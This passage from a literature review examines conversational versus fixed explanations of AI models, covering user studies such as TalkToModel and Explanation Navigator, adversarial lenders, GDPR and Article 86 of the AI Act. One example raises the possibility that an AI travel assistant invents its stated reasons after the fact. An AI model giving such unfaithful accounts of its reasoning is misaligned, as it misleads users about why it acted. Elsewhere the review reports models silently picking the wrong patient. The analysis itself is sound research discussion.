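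A later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find a benefit. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

These three studies compared the same doctors under different conditions. The neurosurgeons always saw the maps last, so some of the change could be due to practice. Assigning doctors to separate groups avoids this problem. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to different formats, including a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, and a diagnosis with written reasoning. This design can separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the diagnosis itself.

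*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* also used separate groups, in this case of clinicians identifying genetic conditions from photographs of faces. One group saw the AI's predictions, and the other also saw saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. The clinicians found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses overall.

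## Is an explanation a finished product or an exchange?

Most people in these experiments received an explanation but had no way to ask about it. Watson's third criticism is that nearly all explanation methods work like this. The software computes weights, a heatmap or a counterfactual once, and the explanation ends there. Watson found a few interactive methods, but none had become popular. Watson sees a successful explanation as more of a process than a product, because the person asking can follow up on whatever still puzzles them.

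### Explanation as conversation

In the twentieth century, many philosophers treated an explanation as an argument or a model with certain features. Bas van Fraassen objected in 1980 that this leaves out the person asking. He argued that a description relates a theory to a fact, while an explanation relates both to a context. This is because an explanation answers a question, and the information requested depends on the context.

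Douglas Walton later described explanation as a dialogue in which one person passes understanding to another. The dialogue ends when the recipient shows that they have understood. Walton borrowed a distinction between three kinds of explanation. A trace explanation lists the steps a system took, a strategic explanation describes its general approach, and a deep explanation fills gaps in the recipient's knowledge. Watson says current methods provide trace and strategic explanations at best. A deep explanation is harder to automate because someone first has to find out what the recipient doesn't know.

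Research on how people explain things to each other supports the same conclusion. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) cite Lombrozo's view that an explanation is both a product and a process, and a 2019 survey in which Miller divides the process in two. In the social process, the explainer gives the recipient enough information to understand what caused an event. In the cognitive process, the recipient works out the best cause by comparing what happened with something that didn't happen.

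In 1990 Hilton distinguished explaining an event from finding its cause, which one person can do alone. Explaining takes two people, so the usual rules of conversation apply. An explanation should be truthful, relevant and clear, and should give the right amount of information, which depends on what the other person already knows.

Rohlfing and colleagues (2021) go further. According to *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo and Guha, 2025), they hold that the explainer and the recipient build the explanation together, much as a teacher and a student do when the student is trying to grasp a new concept.

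### Two conversations about one output

Watson's argument draws on these ideas and has roughly five steps:

1. Whether an answer explains something to a person depends on what they know and what they want to do.
2. People who ask about a model differ in both respects.
3. An answer often raises further questions.
4. No output computed in advance can anticipate all of those questions.
5. A method that produces only a fixed output will therefore leave many people without the explanation they need.

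The earlier two-feature example with Jack and Dr Jill shows how this could happen. The software estimates Jack's probability of disease at 0.90, and the explanation consists of Shapley values of 0.54 for a blood marker and 0.34 for heart rate.

Jack wants to get better, preferably without the aggressive treatment, so he asks whether a slower heart rate would change the diagnosis. Suppose Dr Jill runs the software on his record with a normal heart rate and the probability falls to 0.25. When Jack asks whether he should take a drug to slow his heart, Dr Jill has to tell him that the drug might change the software's output without affecting the disease. He then asks how to find out whether he really has the disease, and for that he needs another medical test.

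Dr Jill wants to recognise the disease earlier in other patients, so she asks the company whether the blood marker is a warning sign by itself. The marker alone raises the expected probability only to 0.30, and the heart rate alone only to 0.10. The software is therefore responding mainly to the combination, which the two Shapley values don't show. She then asks how many past patients with this combination had the disease. Someone has to look at patient records to answer that.

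Jack and Dr Jill want different things, but this shows only that explanations should be tailored. The software could ask users about their role and purpose, then give each a single report. Van Fraassen's theory doesn't require more than this, since one reply can answer one question in its context. The case for an exchange rests on the follow-up questions. Jack's question about the drug revealed a misunderstanding that nobody could have found by asking about his role.

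Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, give a similar example from teaching. A student, Kimi, gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives the same correct explanation each time. Kimi's real difficulty is knowing which term to isolate first. A human tutor would notice the pattern and try another approach, or ask Kimi what had gone wrong.

### Could a better product do the same work?

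The claim that no fixed output could cover the questions people will ask is too strong. Suppose Jack's record had 20 yes-or-no entries, and he only wanted to know what the software would output if up to three of them were different. There are 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350 such changes, and a computer could work out all the answers in advance. Jack would struggle to find the few he needed in a printed list, but he could find them with a search tool.

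A good report with a tool for querying the model could therefore provide much of what Watson wants. Using the tool is a way of following up, so this partly concedes Watson's point. But nobody would be there to correct Jack, who could query the model repeatedly and still believe that slowing his heart would cure him.

Watson could be read as describing either what an explanation is or how best to deliver one. The first reading, that an explanation is an exchange, is hard to reconcile with Woodward's conditions, which Watson uses to define a causal explanation. The statement "With a normal heart rate, the software would not have diagnosed the disease" can be part of an account that meets those conditions even if nobody asks a further question.

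Watson also says that if van Fraassen is right, no objective conditions are necessary and sufficient for a successful explanation. The two views are compatible if Woodward's conditions determine which answers are correct and the context determines which correct answer helps. An exchange is then a good way to find that answer and make sure the person understands it. Rohlfing and colleagues' idea of building an explanation together also makes sense, as long as the participants don't determine which answers are correct. Jack can help decide which question to answer and in how much detail, but he can't decide what the software would output for a lower heart rate.

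### When a satisfying exchange misleads

People can leave a conversation satisfied with an explanation that is false. In another of Mathur and Desai's examples, David asks an AI travel assistant why it recommended a destination. The assistant replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and enjoying the outdoors, so it prioritized family-friendly parks. David is happy with this answer, but he can't tell whether those preferences affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put the reason together afterwards.

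Merhout and Inclezan say it is ultimately up to the recipient to decide whether an explanation is sound or sufficient. David can judge whether he has heard enough, but not whether the explanation accurately describes the assistant. Baer and colleagues' experiment showed that people's sense of understanding a model can be a poor guide to whether they can predict what it will do.

Walton's requirement that recipients show their understanding is more demanding, provided they have to do it through a task they could fail. Before the conversation ends, Jack could try to predict the software's diagnosis for several altered versions of his record. If his predictions are wrong, either he has misunderstood the explanation or the explanation is wrong.

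A longer exchange is also more likely to contain an error. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, ten answers have about a 40% chance of including at least one error. This makes Watson's demand for error rates harder to meet, and Watson accepts that the demands on explanation methods may sometimes be incompatible. The conflict is less serious when the answers come from running the model, as they did for Jack's altered heart rate, than when someone has to infer them.

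### When people need a fixed record

Exchanges are also hard to repeat. Kalo and Guha note that evaluating dialogue systems with people is difficult and that the results are not necessarily repeatable. This matters for fairness as well as research, since two loan applicants with identical records could learn different things because only one of them knew what to ask.

A refused applicant may also need a written statement that they can show to a lawyer and that the lender can't change later. The US adverse action notices discussed earlier provide such a record. A transcript of a conversation would help, but it would contain only answers to the questions the applicant asked.

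However, a fixed document isn't necessarily repeatable either. In the study of circuits in GPT-2, Mahale also generated statements to tell the person affected by a decision which part of the input mattered. Even in the simplest version, which allowed only two possible statements, 39.5% of pairs of analyses produced different statements, out of a possible maximum of about 50%. An applicant could receive a clear, permanent document that would have been different if another competent analyst had prepared it.

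For most purposes, an explanation can be both a record and an exchange. A lender could give every refused applicant the same kind of written statement, then answer questions and record the replies. The statement would guarantee a minimum explanation to applicants who don't know what to ask.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Jack can assume that Dr Jill wants him to understand, but a refused loan applicant can't assume this about the lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts, such as debugging and scientific research, from adversarial ones, where the parties' interests conflict. A lender that expects an applicant to use its explanation against it has an incentive to give one that is hard to challenge.

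It can often do so without saying anything false, because it chooses the explanation method, the settings, the comparison data and the model. Using a common type of black-box model on a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. They argue that there is no principled way to choose among them.

An explanation can depend heavily on the comparison used to produce it. Suppose a lender scores applicants by subtracting debt from income, in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 30. It refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 30, who scores 0. The lender can calculate Shapley values by comparing this person with either of two approved applicants.

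| Approved applicant | Score | Shapley value for income | Shapley value for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 60, debt 25 | 35 | −30 | −5 |
| Income 35, debt 5 | 30 | −5 | −25 |

Both explanations are correct, but the applicant would conclude from the first that income was the main problem and from the second that it was debt. Bordt and colleagues show a similar reversal with artificial data on two groups of people, where changing the comparison data moves almost all of the credit from one feature to the other.

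Explanations also depend on which model the lender trains. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a person. In an experiment with the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

This is weaker evidence that lenders can mislead applicants. If a change would secure a loan from one model but not from the other, the two models treat that application differently. The applicant needs to know about the model that refused them, and a counterfactual for that model can be accurate. When choosing a model, though, the lender could consider which explanations it would have to give. Other researchers have shown that explanations can be designed to hide a model's bias.

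More conversation wouldn't necessarily help the applicant. Bordt and colleagues point out that we usually learn to trust experts over time, by checking their decisions and explanations. Experts who expect to deal with us again have a reason to be honest, because a false explanation could lose them that trust, but a loan refusal is often a single encounter. Follow-up questions might expose a contradiction, but they might also help the lender find the explanation the applicant is least likely to dispute.

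Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner who can query the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model directly. For example, the examiner could choose a set of applications and compare how the model treats different groups. This is good advice for detecting discrimination, but most applicants can't query the model, and they want to know about their own case.

A regulator could reduce the lender's freedom by specifying the question an explanation must answer. It might require the lender to state, with every refusal, the smallest change that would have secured the loan, using a fixed measure of distance. The choice of measure would be somewhat arbitrary, but the lender could no longer choose whichever of 100 counterfactuals suited it best. An examiner could check with one query to the model that the stated change would work, but would need many more to check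 that no smaller change would.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Bordt and colleagues wrote in 2022, no court had authoritatively settled how much explanation this required.

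The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The judgment, as quoted by the data-protection site datenschutz-notizen, requires a concise and intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied".

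The credit scoring company doesn't have to disclose its algorithm, but it can't rely on business secrecy to withhold information from an authority or court, which must weigh the interests on both sides, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* (a machine translation in which "must not" means "need not").

The words "actually applied" seem to exclude an account that is plausible but untrue of the system. A written explanation could meet the ruling's standard, but only if the customer can use it to contest the decision before a human. The ruling therefore connects the document to a later exchange. This exchange is narrower than the one Watson has in mind, where the person can keep asking questions until they understand.

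*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also gives people a right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation using a high-risk AI system. These must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most types of system listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

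Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant refused by a loan officer who relied on a score. That applicant would need to know how much weight the officer gave the score, which no feature attribution can show. But the article provides a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, and it provides no right to contest the decision or to have follow-up questions answered.

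Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments published in July 2026 left it unchanged but postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. For systems listed in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before then, because it depends on a system being high-risk.

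The amendments, as published on EUR-Lex, create a further gap. If a high-risk system is already in use before the postponed rules apply, the Act covers its operator only if the system's design later changes significantly. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Read literally, the rule for systems already in use would let a private lender introduce a scoring system in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Applicants refused by a fully automated decision would still have their rights under the GDPR, but those refused by a loan officer who relied on the score might not.

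## What have experiments with interactive explanations found?

To answer follow-up questions about a model, a system has to turn each question into something it can calculate. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that does this for any classifier that uses tabular data. TalkToModel works in four steps:

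1. A language model translates the user's question into a short program. A question about what would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10 becomes a filter on age, a change to BMI and a prediction.
2. The system runs the program on the model and the data.
3. It inserts the results into a prewritten template.
4. The user asks again. Special operations look up earlier filters, so that "these people" still means the patients over 30.

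In one sample conversation with TalkToModel, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of patients over 30, and for 69.9% of them after their BMI is raised by 10. The user then asks how important BMI is for this group, which two features matter more, and which patients the model tends to get wrong. TalkToModel answers the last question with a set of rules. It shows that one of them covers only two patients, so the user can see how little evidence that rule has.

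When a user asks which features matter, TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME with different neighbourhood sizes. Unless the user requests a particular method, it selects the one whose top features affect the output most when changed slightly. This spares the user a technical decision but also hides that decision from them. The choice matters because LIME and SHAP measure different things, and small changes mainly test how sensitive the output is near the input. TalkToModel could therefore select a description of local slopes over a correct account of how far each feature moved the output from a baseline.

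### Finding answers more easily

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular point-and-click dashboard. Participants used each to answer five multiple-choice questions, such as whether glucose mattered more than age to one prediction. They could also answer "could not determine".

| Participants | Questions answered, dashboard | Questions answered, TalkToModel | Correct among those answered, dashboard | Correct among those answered, TalkToModel |
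|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 healthcare workers | 74.7% | 86.2% | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| 13 machine-learning professionals | 73.8% | 93.9% | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the professionals. One professional preferred to look at the data directly.

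Participants had the tool in front of them while they answered, so these large gains show that conversation made answers easier to find. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for a single prediction, which took several steps to look up. The gains do not show that participants learned to predict the model's outputs.

### What language models have changed

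TalkToModel's translator needed training on 20,000 to 40,000 generated examples for each new dataset. The best version translated 64% to 77% of test questions exactly, depending on the dataset. Newer systems give a general-purpose language model a list of functions with descriptions, and the language model chooses among them without special training.

In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) tested six language models in this role, using 343 conversational turns about a model that predicts heart disease. The best, a version of Gemma 4, responded with the right functions and details 89.8% of the time, while the worst, Kimi K2.5, did so 72.0% of the time. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026.

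Some of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. When a question didn't specify a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying the user, who would then get a correct explanation for the wrong patient.

In 97 of the turns, the right response was to run nothing, for example because no function could answer the question. The Gemma model correctly ran nothing in 92% of these turns, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in only 67%. Some models responded to questions about treatment by running a series of explanations of the patient's prediction. If Jack asked such a system whether a drug to slow his heart would help, he might get a list of Shapley values when the system should have said that it couldn't answer.

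Language models can also write the answers, but Barbu and colleagues chose not to allow this. Their system displays results in templates without passing them to the language model, which keeps patient data private and prevents the model from misreporting a result. However, the system can't reword a result for someone who has misunderstood it.

They also compared their assistant with a dashboard that offered the same explanation methods, though only five participants completed the study properly. With the assistant, four of the five correctly named the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction, while with the dashboard all five instead named the feature that mattered most to the model overall. But when asked to describe the model that made the predictions, one participant described the assistant's language model, a confusion that a dashboard wouldn't cause.

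### Correcting conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

People can read an explanation correctly and still draw conclusions from it that don't follow. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first studied this by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. They showed each participant three explanations of why a model had given an applicant called Alex a low credit score: a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual, and a set of curves. Each curve showed how Alex's score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same.

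Participants generally understood what each explanation showed directly. But all nine also used the curves to judge which features had contributed most to Alex's score, usually by picking the steepest curve. A steep curve for on-time payments means that changing the payment rate would move the score a lot, but Alex's current rate may not be what lowered it. Seven participants assumed the features in the counterfactual were the most important, and four thought the SHAP values showed which way to change a feature.

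Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. Participants tended to settle on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation didn't reliably correct the mistakes either. One participant read the SHAP values and still believed that the features in the counterfactual must be the important ones.

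Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, that corrects the misreading before supplying the missing information. It works from a written description of each explanation method: its purpose, how it works and what it can't show. For each question, it does the following:

1. Identify what the user wants to know.
2. Check whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
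3. If not, say why not.
4. Show an explanation that can answer it, and say why it is suitable.

If a user looking at a curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve can't be used to rank features because it shows the effect of varying only one at a time. It then shows the SHAP values.

The researchers tested this online with 316 people, each of whom saw either SHAP values or curves. One group got only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second used a chatbot that stopped after step 3, and a third used the full version. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

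Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the chatbot. Four could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Condition | SHAP values, answerable questions | SHAP values, unanswerable questions | Curves, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that states limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
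| Full Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full version greatly improved people's ability to recognise what the explanation couldn't show, although they still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. (The overall scores reported for SHAP values in the first and last rows are four to five points higher than these figures imply, but the order is the same.)

With the full version of the chatbot, participants' accuracy on the answerable questions rose by about 13 percentage points for both SHAP values and curves, so the chatbot seems to have done more than teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often. They often saw that reply, because more than three-quarters of the questions they asked the chatbot went beyond the explanation on the screen. But if they had only picked up the habit of giving it, their accuracy on the answerable questions should have fallen.

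It is less clear that conversation was responsible. People who saw only the explanation spent about 10 minutes on the study, while the chatbot groups spent about 16. The chatbot groups also received instructions to look for what the explanation could and couldn't show. Comparing the two chatbot groups with each other is fairer. The full version had an advantage of 16 points for SHAP values and 26 for curves, which is good evidence that step 4 adds something to step 3.

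The experiment had no group that received the same warnings and extra charts on a printed page, so it could not test whether people need an exchange or just a better document. It also had no group whose chatbot supplied the right explanation without first correcting the misreading. The researchers left that group out because the approach had failed in the interviews, but nine interviews are weak evidence that it would fail in general.

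People who saw SHAP values rated them as less detailed after using the chatbot that only stated limits than after seeing the explanation alone. Their understanding had improved, however, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings might have removed a feature that was helping.

### Comparisons with fixed explanations

The clearest evidence for interaction comes from *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024). Participants learned about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. One group chose questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window, while the other got the same answers all at once in a report. Both groups then predicted the model's outputs without help. The interactive group did better (p = 0.004), although the two groups had done about equally well before seeing any explanations. The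 groups didn't differ in how well they felt they understood the model.

The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final predictions with a feature that the model ignored. A worse explanation could lead more people to make that mistake, and excluding them would hide that effect. The interactive group never typed a question, so the benefit may have come from seeing one answer at a time rather than from anything specific to conversation.

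A larger study found much less benefit when people used explanations to make decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some groups could also consult explanations through a dashboard, a chat with a menu of questions, or a chat with a language model.

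| | Advice only | Dashboard | Menu chat | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when only they were right | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Average time in the study | 22 min | 34 min | 52 min | 62 min |

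The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.059). All the explanation tools made people follow the AI more, including when it was wrong. People who chatted with the language model abandoned correct answers most often, and significantly more often than people who used the dashboard. Another version of the menu chat, which steered people back to the reasons for their first decision, didn't help either.

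In their abstract, He and colleagues report that conversation improved understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference in either. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the others on one measure of understanding. That measure compared the features people said had influenced their own decision with the features that had the top SHAP values for the model, so someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would also score badly. The AI was wrong on only three applications, so the figures for keeping a correct answer despite its advice rest on at most three applications per person.

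*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) compared conversation with a stronger fixed alternative. The study's 42 participants predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a deliberately weakened model, and all received the same plots of how each feature affected the model's predictions. One group could ask a language model about the plots, and the other could read a set of written questions and answers. The researchers removed both kinds of help before the test.

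| | Conversation | Written questions and answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% | 47% | 20% for guessing |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong | 34% | 31% | 17% for guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues don't expect a much larger sample to change this, but their data don't rule out a useful effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in prediction error, calculated from their figures, runs from about 10 rentals in favour of conversation to about 15 against it. Both groups beat the model, but every participant had help, so we can't tell whether the help contributed or whether people relied on what they already knew, such as that fewer people cycle in high winds.

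These results may conflict less than they seem to. Conversation helped when the alternative made people search through a dashboard or read everything at once, and when the task was to find or learn facts about the model. It added little when the alternative was already selective and well written. Its effect on decisions is more worrying, and fluent text may be part of the reason. The experiment on persuasive explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, discussed earlier, involved no conversation, but reliance on wrong predictions still rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones.

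### Building explanations jointly

Some researchers want users to help shape the explanation as well as choose the next question. Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Context*, propose a framework with three levels. The first produces an explanation faithful to the model, the second lets users refine it, and the third uses a language model to put it into everyday words. They support the proposal with illustrative case studies.

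Kalo, Guha and colleagues built a working prototype that draws its answers from provenance records, which show where a system's data came from and how the system processed them. They tested it on six simulated users, such as a "data skeptic" and a "curious citizen", each played by a language model. Another language model rated the three-turn conversations. Average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement.

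Testing with simulated users is an easy way to find faults in a prototype, but it can't show that a person would understand the explanation, because a simulated user may already know what the real one needs to learn. Mathur and Desai offer scenarios and questions for future research rather than a system. They suggest studying explanations during real conversations, since the same explanation may work differently after a frustrating exchange.

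Of these systems, Explanation Navigator comes closest to a tested version of joint construction, because its replies depend on the misunderstanding a user's question reveals. But the user doesn't contribute to the explanation's content. Whether jointly constructing an explanation works better than answering questions well remains untested.

### How could an exchange be severely tested?

A severe test is one that a bad exchange would probably fail. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its chatbot helps refused applicants understand its loan model, which requires an income of at least £50,000 and debt of at most £20,000. The bank could randomly assign people to three groups. One talks to the chatbot, one spends the same amount of time reading a document with the same information, and one talks to a sham chatbot that is just as fluent but describes a different model.

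The sham model could ignore debt and approve anyone with an income of at least 50. Both models refuse an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 30, so a conversation about that applicant would seem equally sensible with either chatbot. But the real chatbot would say that a higher income alone isn't enough to get approved, and the sham one would say that it is.

Before the experiment starts, the bank should choose the cases that participants will predict, including some on which the two models differ. One could be an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 30, whom the real model refuses and the sham model approves. If people who used the real chatbot are no better at predicting this refusal than people who used the sham, they learned nothing about the role of debt from the conversation. If both groups also report the same trust and understanding, those ratings are poor evidence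 of the explanation's quality. The bank would need to tell the sham group the truth afterwards.

None of the experiments in this section included a sham conversation. Baer and colleagues used a similar control for fixed explanations by shifting heatmaps, and found that people noticed only some of the errors.

The bank also needs to check the chatbot's answers. For each one, an examiner can ask whether the system ran the right operation on the right applicant and reported the result correctly. Prewritten templates largely prevent reporting errors, but Explanation Navigator uses a language model to write its replies. The researchers checked 100 of the 1,251 questions people asked it and found that it had chosen the right tool for 83. They didn't check the wording of the replies in the same way.

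An error rate that looks acceptable for one answer can be too high for a conversation. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in ten answers is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.5% per answer. An examiner would need to check about 585 randomly chosen answers and find no errors to have good evidence of such a low rate, by the same arithmetic as for Jack's age.

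Errors in a real conversation are unlikely to be independent. If the system picks the wrong patient at the start, every later answer may be about that patient. For the same average error rate, more conversations will then be error-free, but the others will contain many more errors. An examiner should therefore report how many conversations contain an error, as well as how many answers do.

Finally, the bank should test people again some weeks later. In the experiments by Mindlin, Kruschel, Xuan and their colleagues, participants took the test without the tool, but in the same session. An applicant may not reapply for months, and by then could have forgotten the correction and returned to the original misreading.
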